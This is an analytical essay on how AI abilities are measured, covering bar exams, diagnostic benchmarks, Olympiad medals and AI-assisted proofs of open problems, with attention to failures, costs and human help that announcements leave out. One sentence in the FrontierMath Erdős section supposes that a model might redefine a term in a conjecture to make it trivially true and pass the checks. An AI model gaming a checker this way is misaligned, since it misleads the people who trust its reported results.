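GPT-4's results lend some support to the objection. The examiners put both halves of the exam on the same scale, and Martínez expects people's scores on the two halves to be highly correlated. GPT-4 scored 158 on multiple choice and 140 on writing. Most people who matched its multiple-choice score would probably have written better essays, and lawyers spend far more time writing than answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 showed the same weakness on a school exam in English literature, where it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

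HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar finding from medicine. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested the models on several stages of clinical reasoning. The models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors normally use such a list to reach a diagnosis, so someone who saw only the final answers would credit the models with a skill they partly lacked. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because people also find it hard to draw up a good list from little information.

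Other signs of shallow reasoning have faded quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got a business-school question wrong after the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell changed it in ways that wouldn't have fooled a person. In a brief experiment reported in a comment on their article, GPT-4 answered the altered question correctly every time.

### What would show that an exam predicts professional work

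The disagreement between Katz and his critics is about facts, and an experiment could settle much of it. Suppose that a large law firm gave the same drafting and research assignments to 100 junior lawyers and 20 AI models, and that senior lawyers marked the work without knowing who had done it. Let $X$ be a score on the bar exam and $Y$ the quality of the work. The firm could then fit one line for the people and another for the models:

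$$Y_{\text{people}} = a + bX \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{models}} = a' + b'X$$

If $b'$ were close to zero, the exam would be useless for predicting a model's work. If $b'$ were positive, models with better exam results would do better work, so the exam would at least help the firm choose between them. But a score of 298 would mean the same for a model as for a person only if the two lines roughly coincided. If they didn't, junior lawyers with that score might produce a usable draft 80% of the time and models only 50%. The exam could then be a good compass for comparing models, in Koyejo's terms, but a misleading certificate of how well they do the work.

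The firm would have to compare models of about the same age, so that release dates alone didn't produce the correlation. It might also find that $b$ is small. Martínez gives reasons to doubt that the exam is very informative even about people: it covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, its multiple-choice questions don't resemble legal work, and candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass.

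Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misguided to compare professionals with machines, and want researchers to study professionals who use AI in their jobs instead. Such a study would be more useful to a law firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool. But it wouldn't show what a model can do alone, which is what most people take an exam result to show.

### What has replaced the exams

By 2026 professional exams had lost most of their value as evidence of progress because the models did too well on them. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that AI has become very good at getting "a 100% pass rate" on the multiple-choice questions researchers usually use to compare it with doctors. None of the nine tests in the November 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index is a professional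 exam.

Tests built from paid work, such as GDPval, have partly replaced professional exams. In medicine, researchers have turned to real and simulated cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs got worse after treatment, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI model read the records and correctly suspected a link to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 consistently did better than physicians on a range of diagnostic reasoning tasks, but doctors should use these models for second opinions until researchers have tested them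 on patients during actual care.

Microsoft went further in a study that *Science* published in October 2026, by making the AI collect the information itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an earlier version, which used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, can ask questions and order tests for as long as they like, and must then commit to a single diagnosis.

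A language model with access to the full case file plays the patient and the laboratory, and gives a finding only when asked. If the file has no result for a test, the model generates a plausible one. In pilot studies it had replied "not available", from which people could tell that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model scores the final answer from 1 to 5. An answer is accepted if it scores 4 or 5, which means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the correct diagnosis.

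Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel, also running on o3, considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked. The patient admitted it, and a few tests confirmed it, at a total cost of $795. A multiple-choice exam would not have shown this difference, because the question would have supplied the facts.

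Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in the study in *Science*, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the very hard journal cases and the physicians on 36%. On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

The human score again depends on the test conditions. In the 2025 version, the physicians had to work without references, so that they couldn't find the published cases online, and they averaged 20%. Microsoft could then say that its system was four times as accurate. The physicians in the *Science* study could use textbooks and the internet, and MAI-DxO was a little over twice as accurate as they were, although its own accuracy had hardly changed. The higher physician scores may be partly due to different physicians taking part. The newer comparison is fairer, and it addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint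 that people taking exams lack the internet access they have at work.

Both versions tested only generalists. A report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), points out that in practice specialists or whole teams would handle cases as complex as those from the journal. Nori and colleagues also ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or with a hospital's combined staff, and they chose the single physician. The result therefore shows that the AI beats family doctors at cases they would refer to someone else, an ability that would be most useful where no referral is possible. The emergency cases were a better match for the people who attempted them, and the gap there was smaller but still 33 points.

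The study also deals with contamination better than the 2023 exams did, though not completely. In 2025 Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing the system. Most appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. That check doesn't cover GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which did best in the 2026 study, because they are newer than the models it was designed for. The emergency cases come from hospital records that researchers need permission to use, so a model is less likely to have been trained on them.

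Microsoft's design answers the objection that a machine may have one skill without the others that accompany it in people, at least for some skills, by testing them directly. The score depends on how well a model chooses the next question and when it stops ordering tests, so these abilities don't have to be inferred from a good exam result. The models differed widely at this in 2025, when GPT-4o got 49% of the cases right without the panel and o3 got 79%. But the simulated patient replies in typed clinical language and never forgets, lies or misunderstands unless the case file says so. None of the journal cases in the 2025 version involved a healthy person, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation didn't establish what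 would happen to real patients.

Microsoft's researchers next plan to work with Beth Israel to test whether the system can decide which patients in emergency waiting rooms need care first. Many of those patients will have nothing seriously wrong with them.

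## Olympiad medals: what six problems can show

Critics could dispute GPT-4's rank on the bar exam because the examiners don't publish the scores of the people it was compared with. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), however, publishes every contestant's score on every problem, so anyone can look up how many contestants scored below a given mark. AI systems went from a silver-medal score on IMO problems in 2024 to full marks in 2026. But each contest has only six problems, which limits what even a perfect score can show.

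### How the contest works

Each country sends up to six students under 20, who work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems they haven't seen before. They answer with written proofs, and experts mark each proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. In an Epoch AI preview of the 2025 contest, Burnham explains that graders give partial credit sparingly. A contestant who finds the right number without proving it gets at most one of the seven points. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. A competent mathematics undergraduate might find the easy ones routine, while the hard ones sometimes defeat professional mathematicians.

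An IMO medal depends on how the other contestants did. Under the rules described in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), about half of the contestants get a medal, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one in twelve wins gold. A jury votes on the cut-offs after the marking. Since 2015 its members have voted using charts that show how many medals each option would produce, but not the scores, which makes it harder for them to favour their own students.

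The score needed for gold changes from year to year. It was 24 in 2021 and 35 in 2025, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*. A contestant with four complete solutions, worth 28 points, would have won gold in 2021 but silver in 2024.

Ties can also affect which medal a score earns. In 2025, 46 contestants had exactly 35 points, the same as the best AI systems. The jury could give gold to all of them, for a total of 72 gold medals, or to none, for a total of 26. Under the ratio in the rules, there would have been about 54, and the jury chose 72. If the cut-off had been one point higher, the same five AI proofs would have earned silver. Medals are also "a fickle metric" for AI, according to Burnham, because people and machines find different problems difficult, but only people's scores determine the cut-off.

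### From silver to full marks

| Year | Gold cut-off | Gold medallists | Best announced AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 58 of 609 | 28 |
| 2025 | 35 | 72 of 630 | 35 |
| 2026 | 29 | 55 of 666 | 42 |

In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six Olympiad problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems in a formal language of its own. The programmer Simon Willison notes that people first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and that the systems took up to three days to solve them.

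AlphaProof's most notable success was the last problem, which almost none of the students solved. It asked for a proof that any function with one property must also have another. AlphaProof applied the given property over and over until it had what Burnham describes as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, whereas a person would build up general facts about such functions. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looked like AlphaProof's. The system failed on two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) that didn't seem to have a mechanical solution of this kind.

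A year later OpenAI and Google each announced that their systems had scored 35 points. This time the systems were language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. According to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators officially graded its proofs. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't enter the competition but tested its model on the problems. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark the results.

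Neither company had released its model. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics contests, found that the models available to the public at the time scored below 40% on the same problems, or fewer than 17 points.

The first perfect scores by AI systems came in July 2026, when the contest was held in Shanghai. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (which runs the social network RedNote), each announced a score of the full 42 points. Only seven of the 666 students matched that score.

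The exam was hard even for strong teams. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), the American team came second overall, but two of its six members scored zero on the second problem, and the team earned only 27 of 42 possible points on the third.

### Whether the 2025 medals showed anything new

In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham says he thinks that year's problems, by bad luck, gave the models almost no chance to show a new ability. He doesn't dispute their scores.

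His main evidence is a set of difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. On Chen's scale, which goes up in steps of five, a problem rated 5 is easy by IMO standards and one rated 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Both AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | solved |
| 2 | geometry | 20 | solved |
| 3 | number theory | 25 | solved |
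| 4 | number theory | 15 | solved |
| 5 | algebra | 15 | solved |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | failed |

In 2025, five problems were rated 25 or below for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a rating only two other problems had received in that time. An AI that could solve problems rated up to 45 would probably have got the same score that year as one whose limit was 25.

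Earlier systems had already solved problems rated above 25. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, an American contest with the same format. So the five solved problems were not the hardest that AI had solved, and the failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

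Burnham also read the proofs, looking for signs of creativity, and found that the solved problems mostly reward doing the obvious thing. The third problem, for example, concerns functions $f$ on the positive integers for which

$$f(a) \ \text{ divides } \ b^a - f(b)^{f(a)} \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

An obvious first step is to set $a = b = n$. Then $f(n)$ divides $n^n - f(n)^{f(n)}$, and since it also divides $f(n)^{f(n)}$, it must divide $n^n$. Trying prime numbers next gives enough information to solve the rest. Both models took this approach, as people do.

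The first problem, the easiest for people, gave the models more trouble. It involves covering a triangular array of points with straight lines. If there are at least four lines, one has to run along a side of the triangle, and removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so the problem reduces to the case of three lines. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, whereas the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham suspects that the models can't picture the smaller triangle and have to reach the same conclusion with symbols.

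The sixth problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in every row and column is left bare. The answer is 2,112, though the natural guess is 4,048. Burnham infers from the marks that no AI system found the right answer.

His case has some weak points. The ratings are one expert's opinion of what people find hard, and the first problem shows that models can struggle with different things. AlphaProof is also an awkward comparison, because it had days to work, needed people to translate the problems, and could only do mathematics.

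Burnham's forecasts suggest that he learned more than his title implies. Before the contest, he gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two models then each solved five problems, including problem 3. He can reply that problem 3 is normally one of the hard ones but was much easier in 2025, which Chen's rating supports. Still, someone who shared his forecasts in early July had good reason to think more highly of language models by the end of the month.

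### Five proofs in one submission

Burnham does credit the models with submitting five complete proofs without a logical gap when they could submit only one solution to each problem. He counts this as evidence of reliability, and finds it all the more interesting because no program can check a proof in ordinary language the way Lean checks code. But mathematicians agree closely on what makes such a proof valid. If models can learn to meet a standard that people can apply but can't program, they may be able to do so in other fields.

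The contrast with the public models supports him. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the third problem in one of four runs and got partial credit on two others. *MathArena*'s testers attributed much of the shortfall to fairly minor logical errors. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model recognized that it hadn't found the answer to the sixth problem. If so, the model had another quality that users need, since a wrong proof is less harmful when the model reports the failure.

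Five problems are too few to measure reliability, though. Suppose that a model has the same probability $p$ of writing a complete proof for each of the five easier problems, and that its failures are independent. It then solves all five with probability $p^5$:

$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44 \qquad\qquad 0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

A model with an 85% chance of solving each problem would solve all five 44% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance would do so 77% of the time. The better model is therefore less than twice as likely to solve all five. Yet the difference would matter a great deal to someone with a hundred such problems, because the first model would fail on about fifteen and the second on about five. Even a model with a 55% chance on each problem would solve all five about one time in twenty. To have the same chance of solving six out of six, as in 2026, a model would need a 61% chance on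 each problem.

The number of companies that tried also matters. If four companies each had a model with an 85% chance of solving each problem, the chance that at least one model would solve all five is about 90%. OpenAI decided to try its model in 2025 after seeing how it did on related tasks. The IMO said that companies had privately tested their models on the problems, and those with poor results had no duty to announce them.

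More problems would give a more precise estimate of a model's success rate. *MathArena* pools seven competitions with 162 problems in total. If a model's true success rate is 85%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 16 percentage points with five problems and about 3 with 162. Pooling contests turns them into a benchmark, and the result is less dramatic than a medal.

### The dispute over test conditions

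Much of the criticism in 2025 was about how the companies obtained their scores. One complaint was that a system may write many proofs and submit only the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* argues that students would probably score higher too if they could do the same. Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal, cautioned that what AI can do depends on how it is tested.

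In *MathArena*'s runs, a model wrote 32 solutions to a problem for each answer and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and only the winning solution counted. The testers said this improved the results significantly. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported a gold-level score from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a scaffold and no extra training, but nobody had independently verified it when Burnham wrote.

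How much selection matters depends on who selects the proof. A model that picks its own best proof has to tell sound arguments from faulty ones without help, which is a mathematical skill. This takes extra computing, but the result still shows what the whole system can do. When a person picks, that person supplies some of the skill, and only then does selection cast doubt on whether the AI did the work. In both cases, it is unfair to compare the system with a student who writes one proof under time pressure.

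Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said it "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. This applied even to Google's officially graded proofs, because a grader sees only the finished proof. The companies had given some details. OpenAI's researcher Alexander Wei said its model had worked under the same rules as the students (Himalaya Times, 2025), and Axios reported two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools. Google let its model do more reasoning and gave it a collection of past solutions and some general hints, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Students also train on past problems and get advice from coaches, so the hints seem a smaller advantage than the undisclosed computing power.

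Marking was another concern before the contest began. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Myers wrote that a proper comparison with people requires the mark schemes used for the students, which aren't public. He thought companies should have asked the organisers to have official graders mark the AI proofs after the students' work. Google arranged this, but OpenAI didn't. This leaves only a small doubt about OpenAI's score, because outsiders could read its proofs. Burnham examined them and found the logic "perfectly human-like" but the style oddly clipped.

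The companies also quarrelled over when to announce their results, though this has no bearing on what the models could do. GDN Online reports that the IMO had asked the developers it worked with to publish on 28 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google, with permission, on 21 July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited out of respect for the students.

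The 2026 contest addressed the objections about marking and the time limit. According to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a fixed time and could not intervene during the test. IMO organisers then graded the proofs. The rules clearly banned human help, but the company's statement is the main evidence that everyone complied.

Selection and computing remain harder to assess. Xiaohongshu's system was a version of its dots3-note model inside a scaffold that repeatedly wrote proofs and used tools to judge and improve them. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) stresses that this system earned the perfect score, not the model Xiaohongshu later released. Users can't expect the same results from the released model alone. By mid-August, Xiaohongshu still hadn't published its promised technical report.

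Other people's tests of available models partly fill this gap. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that he gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that each scored 42 points. His post is close to an anecdote, since the news report of it omits how many attempts he made and who marked the proofs.

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, described a more careful test in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026). Graders compared each proof with a rubric and reference solutions, without knowing which model had written it. The models had no internet access, and the testers searched the records of each run for signs of browsing. The 12-cent price makes it unlikely that a gold-level score still requires enormous computing power. The graders weren't official IMO graders, and Cline warns that small changes, such as a different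 prompt or another try, can shift scores on so few problems. But others can repeat a test like this, which they couldn't do with the official 2025 results.

### New problems and experienced graders

Unlike many benchmarks, the contest has new problems each year, so a model that takes them straight away can't have memorised the solutions. Problem writers sometimes take ideas from research that no student is likely to have read but a language model may have, which leaves a small loophole. Burnham gives an example from the 2025 USAMO, where models recognised that a problem was related to an obscure topic called Gabriel graphs, though this didn't help them enough to solve it. Once the solutions are online, later models can also memorise them.

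The graders are experienced and mark hundreds of students' attempts at the same problems, so they are likely to notice when a fluent proof skips a step. An automatic comparison of final answers would miss this. Dolinar said the graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The proofs also let other mathematicians see how a system reached its result. Burnham needed them to distinguish AlphaProof's grinding from an insight, because either kind of proof can score 7.

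The human comparison is more solid than it was for the bar exam. A score of 35 in 2025 was in the top 11% of contestants. The contestants include some of the best young mathematicians in the world, and at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, won IMO medals in their youth. But they aren't the 600 best, because every country may send six students whatever its population.

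Olympiad problems are also designed to be solvable in an afternoon. Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In July 2025, he saw no clear sign that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The difficulty Burnham found in 2025 does not apply to the perfect scores of 2026, because they include the hardest problem on the paper. But these scores also saturate the contest, so it can no longer separate the best systems. Testers had already begun to use harder material, such as First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. Castelvecchi reported in *Nature* in June 2026 that the best AI system scored six out of ten on it.

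## AI-assisted proofs: uncounted failures, costs and human help

The Olympiad publishes every contestant's marks, including the zeros, but nobody keeps a complete record of AI attempts at open problems. When a company announces that its AI has proved a conjecture, readers usually can't tell how many other conjectures the system attempted, what the attempts cost or how much a mathematician helped. Without that information, a correct proof is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds.

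Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) is based on his public lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He restates the claim that AI can do research as a sentence in which each "some" is a blank to fill in: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Two people can disagree about AI simply because they fill in the blanks differently.

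Tao finds four shortcomings in the evidence. People announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose what the work cost or how many attempts it took. They also leave it unclear how much human guidance the AI had and how far its solution overlaps with existing literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can tell which model is best at research, or whether an older model would have found the same proof if asked.

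### What announcements leave out

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that, by its account, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 without finding a solution. That number matters because failed attempts are part of the price:

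$$\text{cost per solution} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

A solution cost at most $2,000 if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but up to $20,000 if it tried a hundred. The wording of the announcement could have been the same in either case.

Human help is harder to measure than money, because it can be anything from encouragement to the key idea. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who solved several Erdős problems with AI, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was open. According to Quanta Magazine, they learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Such a prompt contains no mathematics, so it takes little credit away from the model, but the model's success still depended on two people who had worked out how to prompt it.

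A more serious dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) describes the proof as AI-generated and notes that it has a Lean version. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also prompted OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, and OpenAI says these prompts could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026).

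The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but not where the idea came from, so it can't settle this dispute. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed a very hard argument using an approach that people had already chosen. That would still be remarkable, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can find such an approach alone. The best evidence of the idea's origin would be a full record of what OpenAI's staff knew and what they told the agents.

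AI-assisted proofs overlap with the existing literature to varying degrees. In the clearest cases, the AI finds an old solution that people had overlooked. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved between October 2025 and early 2026, mostly through this kind of literature search. For example, Google's Gemini found an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper that solved problem #1089 without mentioning it. In other cases, a model combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do.

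Erdős problem #281, from number theory, is hard to place on this scale. Neel Somani solved it with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* notes that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, though Tao found the new proof "rather different".

One way to remove the doubt is to control what information the AI has. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the "AlphaZero Test", which the mathematician Peter Sarnak proposed in 2026. A theorem prover would get only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, which mathematicians proved decades ago, and would have to decide whether it is true without outside data or theory. The test would be very hard to pass, and it would exclude language models because they learn from the literature.

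### Success rates that count the failures

In April 2026 Tao described AI's results in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). A few sources do report the failures. For example, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI. According to The Decoder, the database showed a success rate of 1% to 2% in January 2026, with most of the successes among the easier problems.

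Tao gave a very similar figure at about the same time, estimating in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help. But the database's figure is a share of attempts, while Tao's is a share of problems, and the difference affects whether retrying helps. If a model had a 2% chance on every attempt at every problem, at least one of fifty independent attempts at a problem would succeed about 64% of the time, since $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$. If the model instead always solved 2% of the problems and never solved the others, its average success rate would be the same, but further attempts would be useless. The repeated runs on FrontierMath Erdős, in which GPT-6 Astra always solved two conjectures and never solved most of the others, look more like the second case.

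In May 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their AI agent had settled nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, of which the agent had clearly solved four. It had settled two of the three parts of another problem and only a variant of a sixth, and the answer to the seventh depended on how one reads the word "density". Counting only the four clear solutions would more than halve the number of successes, even though the agent's proofs would be the same.

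The reported cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If this is the average across all the statements the agent tried, the average cost per success was about 39 times as much, or more than $10,000 for each of the nine.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. This time the company also disclosed how many problems it had given its model. The number was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish such results.

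The success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the share of the results that meet each standard, from which one can work out approximate rates:

| Standard | Share of the 372 | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 100% | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution | 63% | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | about 156 | 4% |

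The release also provides some evidence about human help and cost. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which leaves little room for guidance along the way. According to Leech and colleagues, a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result to about eleven times that amount, or $1,100 to $11,000.

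But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. At least one of the most important results, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more than three hours. Some results also depend on others, so an error in one paper could invalidate several of the successes. For example, a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Within four days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

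It would be tempting to line these rates up and conclude that AI went from 1% or 2% in January to 2.5% in May and 9% in October. The models certainly improved over those months, but the rates can't show by how much. Erdős problems alone vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, according to Tao. Suppose that a model solves half of the easy problems in a collection and 1% of the hard ones. If $e$ is the share of easy problems, its overall success rate is

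$$0.5e + 0.01(1 - e)$$

The same model has a success rate of about 2% when 2% of the problems are easy, and about 9% when 17% are. OpenAI's problems also came from most areas of mathematics, whereas Tsoukalas and his colleagues had to use the Erdős problems that volunteers had already translated into Lean. Tsoukalas's team counted only formal proofs, while OpenAI also counted partial results. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but the fall to 9% hardly means that the company's AI got worse.

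### FrontierMath Erdős

A comparison of models is fair only if they all attempt the same problems on the same terms. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős, which has 68 open conjectures, for this purpose. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Volunteers had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. AI software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked that each one matched the original problem.

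The model works alone, without internet access, for up to 72 hours and $300 per conjecture. It can write programs, run algebra software, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checks that the model's Lean proof is valid, adds no new assumptions and proves exactly the right statement. Without these checks, a model could redefine a term in the conjecture to make the conjecture trivially true.

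Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none.

Astra came close to a score of 4%. OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so the researchers charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the real prices turned out to be about twice as high. By then Astra had spent up to $572 on each conjecture. To correct for this, the researchers counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of #1, the conjecture from 1931. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and it might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

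With only two successes, the score is also very uncertain. Suppose that the 68 conjectures are a random sample of similar ones, and that Astra would solve a share $p$ of all of them. The highest plausible value of $p$ is the one at which two or fewer successes would be a rare piece of bad luck, with a probability of 2.5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{68}{k} p^k (1-p)^{68-k} = 0.025$$

This gives an upper limit of about 10%. The same reasoning for two or more successes gives a lower limit of about 0.4%, and these two limits form the 95% confidence interval. A model that scored zero may still be able to solve such conjectures. A model that solves 4.3% of them would fail on all 68 about one time in twenty, since $(1 - 0.043)^{68} \approx 0.05$. On these scores alone, one of the other four models could be as good as Astra.

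The extra attempts, which Adamczewski and Bloom report separately from the scores, are better evidence that Astra is ahead. Astra disproved #74 in all six of its attempts, each for less than $300. The other four models had one attempt each, and all failed. If all ten attempts had been equally likely to succeed, there would have been only a 1 in 210 chance that the four failures were the other models' four attempts. The scores are from a version of Astra that OpenAI hadn't yet released, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may well do better.

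The experiment's cost data are also unusually complete. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each. With the extra attempts, the total was more than $220,000 for five solutions, or more than $44,000 each. The increase partly reflects repeated attempts at conjectures that Astra had already solved, but most of the money was spent on conjectures it never solved. The cheapest solution cost $47, and an announcement of the five solutions could truthfully have cited that figure.

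### First Proof

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not published. Every problem is therefore known to have a solution, and mathematicians know roughly how hard it is, but the AI has no published solution to look up.

The first round, in February 2026, ran into most of the difficulties on Tao's list. Eleven mathematicians published ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them with AI. Scientific American reports that a partial solution to one problem was soon found in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who had contributed the problem and forgotten that the solution was there. The mathematician Daniel Litt found most of the proofs in circulation to be bogus. OpenAI said that some of its own entries were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The Harvard Mathematics Department says it was sometimes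 hard to separate the AI's contribution from that of the mathematicians guiding it.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran all the tests themselves. Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and promised not to work for AI companies during the project. They described in advance how hard each problem had been. The organisers then gave the candidate problems to several public AI models for up to 30 minutes each, and those models solved none of the ten that made the final set. The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three scaffolds from university teams. Each had 24 hours and no human help.

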